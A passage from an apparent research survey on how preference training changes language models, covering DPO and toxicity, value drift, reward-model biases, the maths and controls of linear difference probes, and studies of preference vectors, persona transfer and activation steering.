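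The rest of the effect is spread across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activity of only the neurons that contributed less, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded the full effect in two. Some overshoot is to be expected because they left out the neurons that contributed more.

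Toxicity also fell without any preference data when each neuron's activity was shifted according to whether its vector pointed towards or away from the toxic direction. With suitable settings, it fell below DPO's level in all four models, although the models did somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. The pretrained networks therefore already contained the components needed to write less toxic text.

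This is the best evidence that DPO can work mainly by changing how existing features affect the output, but it comes from an unusually clean case. Lee and colleagues made the rejected responses by steering GPT-2 with their own toxicity probe, and Yang and colleagues trained on pairs of the same kind. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, and the network may not already have a direction for some of those differences.

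### Values at each stage of training

A model's values, such as its stance on immigration, are harder to locate in activations, but researchers can track them through its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked many checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, then used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

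Instruction tuning had a large and fast effect. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made its answers more supportive instead. These changes matched the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

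Bhatia and colleagues describe the further change from preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF as minimal, although across three topics with UltraFeedback, the largest change in any stance was 13 points for DPO, 20 for PPO and 27 for SimPO. Still, the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, so the labels gave little information about which stance people favoured.

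To test whether this was the reason, the researchers wrote a new dataset in which one response to each prompt supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supporting response as preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and 0 under PPO. PPO's result probably reflects its KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Reversing the labels moved the DPO model only part of the way towards opposition. The same comparisons can therefore produce very different models, depending on the algorithm and on the stances the model already takes.

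None of this shows what happened to the activations, because a model could change its stance by forming a new representation or by using an existing one differently.

### What reward models inherit

Reward models also start out as language models, and they keep some of the original model's value biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

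Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words differed in the same way, even before instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without disappearing. On another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both.

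A plausible explanation is that ordinary comparisons provide little evidence about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom", so many scoring functions fit the data about equally well, and training produces one close to the initial network. The test used single words, while the training data contains long responses, so the differences inherited from the initial network may be smaller for ordinary answers.

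### From "readable" to "instilled"

A probe on the preference-trained Llama 3.2 3B picks the preferred response in 80.4% of Nectar pairs, and a probe on the pretrained model does so in 79.0%. The later training therefore accounts for at most 1.4 points of the accuracy, and that difference is within the margin of error. A researcher who probed only the preference-trained model could wrongly conclude that preference training instilled the preference.

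A larger rise in probe accuracy would be better evidence that training made the representation clearer. KTO raised probe accuracy in Llama from 84.4% to 95.8%. Instruction tuning can't explain this rise, because the model was instruction-tuned before both measurements, but memorised pairs or easier test pairs could. Even if the representation did become clearer, the model might not use it when generating text.

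Training can also change a model's behaviour without increasing probe accuracy. DPO made four models much less toxic by using directions that were already there, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiment it left preferences harder to read in two of three models. A developer who looked for an increase in probe accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour in the first case and might have concluded that training had failed in the second.

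Researchers could run a cleaner test by reversing the labels, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and also measuring the activations. They would train two copies of a model on the same texts, marking the supporting responses as preferred for one copy and the opposing responses as preferred for the other. Any systematic difference between the copies would come from the labels. If a probe could tell support from opposition equally well in both copies and in the original model, but the copies took opposite stances, the labels would have determined how the model used the distinction without creating it. Researchers could then steer both copies along the probe's direction to test whether that distinction drives their answers.

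## What can a probe trained on activation differences recover?

Much of the evidence about what preference training changes comes from linear probes on difference vectors. A few lines of algebra show what these probes can find and what they may fail to distinguish from it.

### From activations to a Bradley–Terry model

To build a difference probe, a researcher runs a frozen language model on a prompt followed by the chosen response and records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token. The researcher does the same for the rejected response and subtracts, which gives the difference vector δ = h_chosen − h_rejected. The probe has a weight for each entry of the vector and predicts

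P(first response wins) = sigmoid(w · δ)

If the chosen response always comes first, every example has the same label. A classifier with an intercept (a constant added to w · δ) could get every example right by making the intercept very large and ignoring the activations. Sinha and colleagues prevent this by adding a mirrored copy of each pair, −δ, with the opposite label. Any constant that helps on the original hurts on the copy, so the best intercept is zero.

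Leaving out the intercept has the same effect. Because 1 − sigmoid(−z) equals sigmoid(z), each mirrored copy then has the same loss as its original and adds no information. The copies are still convenient because standard software requires examples of both labels.

The probe is a Bradley–Terry model whose latent score is w · h, because w · δ equals w · h_chosen − w · h_rejected. Fitting it is the same calculation as training a score head on a frozen network, so it can't determine a zero point or represent cyclic preferences either.

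Tang, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early version, the Bradley–Terry probe, in *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023). They asked 13 language models questions such as which of "sad" and "happy" is more positive, and trained the probe on the difference between the two words' activations. For Mistral-7B, the probe predicted the model's own answers for 93.8% of pairs of actions, 94.1% of pairs of emotions and 79.0% of pairs of numbers, averaged over all layers. An older method, which measures how close a word is to a "positive" group and a "negative" group, reached 73.4% on numbers. Numbers don't sort into two such groups, since 6 ranks above 1 but below 10.

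Tang and colleagues then applied the trained probes to nationalities, religions and political views. Mistral declined to compare these, but the probes ranked European countries above African ones and left-wing views above right-wing ones. This is weak evidence that the model has such preferences. A linear probe ranks any two words it is given, so if one group usually ranks higher, that shows only that its activations tend to lie further along the probe's direction. That direction may not mean the same thing for countries as for emotions. The significance test also treats the pairs as independent, although ten European and ten African countries would give 100 pairs from only 20 names.

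A successful difference probe also doesn't show that the network represents preference as a comparison between two responses, because the probe itself subtracts one response's score from the other's. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew an earlier claim that the network makes such a comparison. In tests on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, with 40,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a difference probe picked the preferred response in 61.5% of held-out pairs. A second probe learned to label single responses as chosen or rejected, then ranked each pair by subtracting one score from the other. It picked the preferred response in 60.8% of pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

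A nonlinear network that read both activations together got 65.6%, and one that scored each response separately got 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it remains unclear whether reading the activations together helps.

### What subtraction removes

Subtracting one response's activation from the other's removes any vector that the prompt adds equally to both, along with anything else the two responses share, such as a polite tone. Everything that differs between them remains, including features that only correlate with the label, such as length when the better responses are usually longer.

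The prompt cancels completely only if its contribution is the same in both activations. Kirin averaged activations over up to 384 tokens. If one reply is longer than the other, the shared conversation makes up a smaller part of the longer reply's average, so some of the conversation stays in the difference. A network can also represent features that depend on both the prompt and the response, such as whether the answer is in the same language as the question. Such a feature stays in the difference whenever one response has it and the other doesn't.

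Subtraction can discard useful context too. A pair of responses about medicine may have the same difference vector as a pair about cooking. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) therefore records how active a cluster of features is across both responses, as well as how much more active it is in the chosen one. The difference measure is based on how many of the cluster's features pass a threshold in each response. If three of four features pass in the chosen response and one passes in the rejected response, the difference is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

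### Different methods, different directions

Different methods can recover very different directions from the same difference vectors. Suppose the vectors have two independent, normally distributed entries, with means 2 and 1 and variances 4 and 0.25.

The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average rejected activation from the average chosen one, which gives the direction (2, 1). But the first entry is much noisier than the second, so a good classifier should rely on it less. The covariance-corrected method divides each entry of the difference by that entry's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), about 56 degrees away from the first direction. When the entries are correlated, it instead multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

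Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, without using the labels. Once the vectors are centred by subtracting their average, that direction is (1, 0).

| Method | Direction | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 89% |
| Covariance-corrected | (0.5, 4) | 99% |
| First principal component | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 84% or 16% |

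Principal components have no natural sign, so labels are needed to choose between the last two results.

With unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression finds the covariance-corrected direction. A strong penalty on large weights pulls that direction towards the difference in means, so two researchers using logistic regression can get different directions if their penalties differ.

The direction that best predicts the label may differ from the direction the network uses to represent the preference. Suppose the network represents a better response by adding (2, 1) to its activation, and everything else is unrelated noise. Difference in means recovers (2, 1), but depending on the noise, the best direction for detecting the preference could be (0.5, 4). *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) recommends difference in means for this reason, after finding it about as accurate as logistic regression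 at classifying true and false statements and better at finding directions that affect the model's output.

The methods can disagree sharply in real models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the developer's instructions and the user's, such as when one asks for structured data and the other for plain prose. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations just before it answered, to predict whose instruction it would follow. The probes used single activations rather than differences, but the same methods apply.

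At their best layers, difference in means reached a balanced accuracy (which weights both outcomes equally) of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and the covariance-corrected method 0.97. The absolute cosine similarity between the difference in means and covariance-corrected directions averaged 0.022 across layers, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Logistic regression and the covariance-corrected method, which should agree on ideal data, had an average similarity of 0.296, or an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Researchers who report a direction for a preference therefore have to say which method produced it.

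### Splitting preferences into several dimensions

A single direction mixes together all the reasons for people's choices. Several recent methods try to separate them.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes the principal components of difference vectors from 550,000 comparisons and treats each component as a separate score head. With hidden vectors from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, one component picked the funnier response in 96.4% of test pairs on humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary score head. Luo and colleagues used the test pairs to choose the best of 100 components, and some categories had little more than 80 pairs. In a category that small, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%, so luck doesn't explain the result, but it does exaggerate the differences between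 components.

The theory behind the method is less convincing. Luo and colleagues centre the difference vectors, which removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, the main thing the labels contribute. They then approximate the Bradley–Terry loss to argue that preference learning resembles principal component analysis. But the constant they leave unspecified in the approximation is −1/4, so with centred data and small scores, the loss is lowest along the direction that varies *least*. The first principal component may still work well because the hidden vectors came from reward models, whose training had probably made the score a large source of variation.

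Another way to divide up the vectors is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of features and approximates each vector as a combination of a few of them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained one on each of seven preference datasets. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. The inputs were differences between text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning, so the features describe the data and not the inside of a trained chatbot. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another checked the description on held-out pairs.

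This approach identifies how a dataset's responses differ and, separately, which of those differences its annotators preferred. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%).

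The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC measures how well predictions separate wins from losses, and guessing gives 0.5. In Community Alignment, a language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 of people's written explanations of their choices matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched one of four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

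*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts with named dimensions instead. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option, condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions such as "privacy" or "emotional depth", and compares options on each one. Linear regression then finds a direction in the embedding space for each dimension. The dimensions account for about 15% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas and films, but only 6% for chatbot responses.

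Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Each person made 20 choices. A preference model restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It did at least as well as a model restricted to principal components.

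Some participants could also confirm or remove the model's guesses about their preferences. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films it made no significant difference (−0.7 points), yet people still preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. So a description that people recognise as their own may predict their choices no better.

Random directions are also a useful comparison for methods that use a model's hidden vectors. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects 256 sparse-autoencoder directions whose features are active more often in one kind of response, preferred or rejected, than in the other. It measures how far a response's activation lies along each direction and trains a small network on about 1,000 labelled examples to turn these measurements into a score. The table compares the selected directions with random ones. For the principal components,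 the figures are accuracies after five labelled comparisons for each type of preference, and the random baseline is the better of two kinds of random direction.

| Method | Test | Selected directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Gemma-2B reward model | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| Principal components | Llama-3-8B reward model | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| SparseRM | SafeRLHF | 94.4% | 93.0% |
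| SparseRM | Red-Teaming | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| SparseRM | TruthfulQA | 93.6% | 90.7% |

A large enough set of random directions preserves much of the information in an activation, and the labels determine how to combine it. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that each direction corresponds to a distinct preference. For Gemma, an ordinary score head that didn't adapt to the five comparisons got 71.4%, so random directions achieved most of the improvement over it. SparseRM's selected directions did no better than the full activation, which gave 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, but they had a small advantage when Liu, Li and colleagues used the scores to filter new training data.

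### When the most prominent feature wins

Methods that ignore labels have a more basic weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, demonstrated it for contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find what a language model knows without being told any correct answers. The method completes each question once with "yes" and once with "no". A probe then gives each version a probability p of being true and minimises

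loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when the question contains an even number of words, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express every such property, so they also ran experiments.

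In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Principal components of the difference vectors predicted which word they had added, but did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Contrast-consistent search often did the same. Both versions of each prompt contained the same added word, so subtracting their activations should have removed its effect if the network had simply added a vector for it. Presumably the network had combined the word with the preceding answer. In another experiment, the prompts included a character's opinion of the film, and the methods predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

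Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout. "Banana" appeared equally often with positive and negative reviews, so it didn't help predict the label, however prominent it was in the activations. The objection therefore applies fully to principal components, but only partly to a difference probe trained on people's choices. Such a probe can ignore a prominent feature unrelated to the choices, although it can't distinguish the reason for a choice from another feature that always accompanies that reason.

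### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 500 comparisons perfectly whatever their labels are, so accuracy on the training pairs means little. On held-out pairs, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got between 49.4% and 49.8%.

A probe can pass the label-shuffling test without having found a preference. When Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled their labels, the centres of the chosen and rejected activations moved closer together, which they took as confirmation of genuine preference structure. But shuffling breaks the link between the label and every feature of the responses, so the same thing would happen if the original separation came entirely from length.

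Mirrored pairs can inflate a probe's test accuracy. If a researcher splits the data at random after adding the mirrored copies, δ can land in the training set and −δ in the test set. A probe without an intercept that gets one right automatically gets the other right. Because of this mistake, Kirin's original probe had an accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 61.5% after Kirin kept both versions of each pair on the same side of the split.

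The order of the responses also matters for models that read both together. Kirin's earlier nonlinear evaluator got 94.9% of pairs right when the preferred response came first and 19.2% when it came second. It had mostly learned to favour the first response. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

Surface-feature baselines test whether shortcuts such as length could explain a probe's accuracy. In Kirin's data, choosing the longer response was right 51.8% of the time, and a regression on length and the overall size of the activations reached 52.9%. The probe therefore detects something beyond these features, though it may still rely on length for some pairs. Measuring that reliance would require pairs of matched length.

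Testing a probe on topics excluded from its training data can expose associations that don't carry over to new topics. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points in the Community Alignment dataset, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A probe could learn this association and do well on similar prompts, but give low scores to good answers to questions about the environment.

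For the instruction-conflict experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a baseline classifier without activations. Its only inputs were which of the 41 conflicts a prompt contained, how each instruction was phrased, and which of the two instructions came from the developer. It reached 0.80, mainly because Llama nearly always followed the user in some conflicts and not in others. The probe's 0.97 is therefore an improvement of 17 points over this baseline, much less than its 47-point improvement over chance.

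Even that may be too generous, because the baseline only adds separate effects for the conflict and for which instruction came from the developer. It can't represent a model that always writes prose, whoever asks for it. Such a model follows the developer in one version of the conflict and the user in the other. A baseline with a separate term for each version could predict this behavior perfectly without any activations.

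## Do a model's own choices lie on a single internal preference dimension?

A language model offered two tasks, or two descriptions of the world, will usually pick one. The methods that turn people's comparisons into scores also work on these choices, and researchers can then look inside the network for a representation that corresponds to the scores.

As with reward models, a perfect fit doesn't show that the network contains a single quantity that functions as the score. To show that the choices lie on one internal dimension, a researcher has to find a direction in the activations and test it in several ways.

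| Test | What the direction has to do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict choices among options that played no part in finding it |
| Generalisation | Keep predicting on new topics, under new instructions and in other roles |
| Control | Change the model's choices when researchers push activations along it |
| Necessity | Change the choices when researchers remove it |
| Uniqueness | Be the only direction that does these things |

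### Fitting scores to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and had them choose "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstone model, in which each outcome has its own mean and spread.

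Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a single coin toss decided each pair. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. In the larger models, linear probes that estimated the mean and spread of an outcome's score from the model's activations did almost as well as scores fitted freely to each outcome.

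*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1, using 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. The model's 102,960 answers had a transitivity rate of 99.78%, and the fitted scores matched its majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. However, the design made consistency fairly easy. Each teaching principle appeared in three versions: one that followed it, a neutral one and one that broke it. A model that always ranked the versions in that order would decide two-thirds of the pairs without weighing one principle against another.

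The cycle rates also depend only on which option wins more often, so they don't show that the Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. And choosing "A" or "B" has no consequences for the model. When Mazeika and colleagues instead asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

### What a neutral option does

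Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that such preferences depend on the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

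They also gave five models survey questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's scores correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels, and even when a long stretch of unrelated programming text came first. All of these versions still forced the model to choose. They had also found that models without a clear preference tend to pick the same letter whatever order the options are in, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging over both orders turns these picks into a 50/50 split, which made the scores fit much better.

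The two sets of results can both be right. A forced choice brings out even a faint tendency, while a neutral option lets the model avoid acting on it. As with human annotators, forced choices can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference plus a habitual way of breaking ties. Training may also have taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal, and the neutral option let it do so. Either way, the neutral answers are a good reason not to read the exchange rates as trades the model would make.

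### The preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks. Each choice had a small consequence, because the model had to carry out the task it picked. The 6,000 tasks came from real chatbot conversations, instruction datasets, competition mathematics and collections of harmful or ethically awkward requests. The researchers then used the choices to fit a score to every task. Any task could be paired with any other, so all the scores share one zero point, unlike the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

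Their probe is a regression on these fitted scores, with a penalty on large weights, not a classifier trained on difference vectors. It predicts a task's score from the activation for that task alone, taken at the end of the user's message. The researchers used 4,000 tasks to fit the weights, 1,000 to set the penalty and 1,000 for testing. They call the list of weights the preference vector. To test how well the method works on unfamiliar topics, they also fitted probes on 13 of 14 topics and tested them on the one left out.

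| Correlation with fitted scores | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| New topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A probe might get these results just by detecting the kind of task. Gemma prefers mathematics, for example, so a mathematics detector would predict many of its choices. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues ran the same regression on embeddings from a separate text encoder. Both models' own activations did better than the embeddings, by a wider margin on new topics. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a much smaller encoder, which reached 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations.

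A harder test keeps the task fixed and changes the model's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and the model chose those tasks more often. Across many such prompts, changes in score and changes in choice rate correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when preferences for the subject and the type of task conflicted, as in a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told to hate cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. The probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

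They also told Gemma to play a sadistic character and gave it conversations in which it had already carried out either a harmful task or a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows the harmful version's average score minus the harmless version's.

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

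Only Gemma's activations changed sign, even though the encoder received the same instructions about the character, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. But in Qwen, and in Gemma at the end of the user's message, the difference only shrank towards zero. The encoder's scores can also reverse in response to instructions, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie.

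### Transfer between personas

Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default assistant with six personas (roles set by a prompt), including the evil character, a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. If the preference vector represented only the assistant's preferences, it should predict another persona's choices no better than the assistant's own scores do.

The assistant's probe beat the baseline for all six other personas. The evil persona's scores correlate with the assistant's at −0.15, yet the assistant's probe, applied to the evil persona's activations, gave predictions that correlated with that persona's scores at +0.24. The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other, and all 42 combinations beat the same kind of baseline.

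Although it beats the baseline, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's scores. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the default assistant reached −0.16 for the same character, so this result seems to depend on details of the set-up. Probes also carried over the preferences of the persona they were trained on. Among pairs of the six non-default personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the scores of its training persona and at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict. With 2,000 tasks in total, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

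### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector controls Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the layer 23 activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other, for 150 pairs of tasks. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation, the chance that Gemma chose the first of these tasks rose from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same length had no effect. Under the six personas, the same vector raised the average chance from about 5% to 95%, and it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

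The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, among pairs where Gemma was already undecided. That report used a probe from layer 31, while the later work found the strongest effect at layer 23, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

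The vector might control the choice by making one task more prominent in the prompt, rather than by representing how much Gemma wants to do it, and Gilg and colleagues don't rule this out. Steering a single task had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down had a far larger effect than steering one up, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly.

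To see how the network carries the decision forward, they also ran each pair in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 56.9% of cases. On a smaller set of prompts where the copy worked about 84% of the time, it still worked 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Part of what the activation stores is therefore a position, something like "take the second one", rather than how good a task is.

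Steering barely worked in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted Qwen's choices slightly better than Gemma's, but the largest shift at the standard strength was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the strength up to fortyfold gave shifts of 5 to 17 points with no clear trend. This was a pilot with ten pairs and six layers. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering at a single layer may work less well in such networks.

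### Removing the direction

A direction can strongly influence a network's choices without being necessary for them. Suppose a network stores a task's score in two separate entries, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are half of A's lead in the first entry plus half of its lead in the second. If A leads by 1 in both, the network picks A 73.1% of the time. A probe can read the score perfectly from the first entry alone, and adding 4 to A's first entry raises the rate to 95.3%. But deleting the first entry from every activation only lowers the rate from 73.1% to 62.2%, because A still leads in the second entry.

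Gemma behaved much like this. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activation of every token and had Gemma choose again. In 98% to 99% of pairs, its most common choice over three attempts stayed the same, even when they removed the vector at layer 23. As the example shows, this measure could miss a general weakening of preferences. Still, the result makes it unlikely that choices have to pass through this one direction.

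Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions and that removing a random direction can damage some of them. They add that removing one dimension out of 5,376 may be too small a change to reveal what the network depends on, although this is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing random directions.

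Other directions besides the preference vector also predict choices. The researchers removed the vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and so on. Accuracy hardly fell on new tasks from familiar topics, but on new topics it collapsed after the first removal. The later probes had apparently learned facts about particular topics, so the original vector stands out for how well it generalises to new ones.

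The first direction has less of an advantage when the model changes persona. Across about 20 persona prompts, the second direction predicted each persona's scores almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. A third direction reached about 0.50 for some personas but only 0.16 for those that reversed Gemma's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues conclude that shifts between personas span at least two dimensions.

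The vector's exact direction also depends on the choice of tasks. Leaving out one source of tasks and refitting everything turned the preference vector by about 45 degrees, although the scores of the remaining tasks barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93 in the worst case.

All of these personas came from prompts. The researchers also put a character into the weights by fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist. The default assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's scores, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked in its own setting (0.94 and 0.71), so the preferences were readable but no longer along a shared direction. Results were different for characters fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. The original model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 ordinary characters, and for a malicious one it reached 0.25, compared with a baseline of −0.14.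 The two experiments differ in model size, architecture and training recipe, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

### Valence, truth and emotion

Preference may be part of a broader judgment dimension. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The first principal component of the model's activations just before it answered accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with its decision. No other component correlated above 0.3.

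The same axis separated good words from bad ones and true statements from false ones. Positions along it correlated at 0.96 with positions along an axis derived from judgments of words, and at 0.995 with positions along one derived from statements about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues call it the valence–assent axis because it covers both "what is good" and "what is true". Steering along it changed judgments in all eight models tested. It also made the models generate made-up reasons for the answer they were steered towards, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

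These correlations don't mean that the axes point the same way, just as correlated scores didn't mean that for ArmoRM's 19 heads. The axis may also have more to do with agreeing than with preferring. When Lu and colleagues steered along it, the model's choices shifted between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". They added the vector to the whole prompt, which can favour the more positive of two words but gives no reason to favour one fruit over another. Gilg and colleagues steered the two options in opposite directions, which is a more direct test of preference. But their vector overlaps with truth, since it separated true from false statements by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen without any training on truth.

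*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), as described by Gilg and colleagues, finds 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each is computed from the difference in average activations between stories about different emotions, and steering along them changes what the model writes. Fear and anger are both unpleasant but lead to different actions, so a single good–bad axis would lose distinctions that affect behaviour. A model can still have a general axis as well as the 171 specific directions if the specific ones share a component.

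### Directions that detect but don't steer

Qwen's readable but ineffective preference vector fits a wider pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole range of directions between the covariance-corrected one and the plain difference in means:

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · difference in means

Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and increasing λ reduces the influence of that covariance. In the earlier two-entry example, setting λ to 0 gives (0.5, 4), and a very large λ gives a vector pointing along (2, 1). Setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, gives (0.33, 0.42), which points between those two directions.

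One study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. Steering has to change whatever later layers respond to, which may include the noisy entries that a detector avoids.

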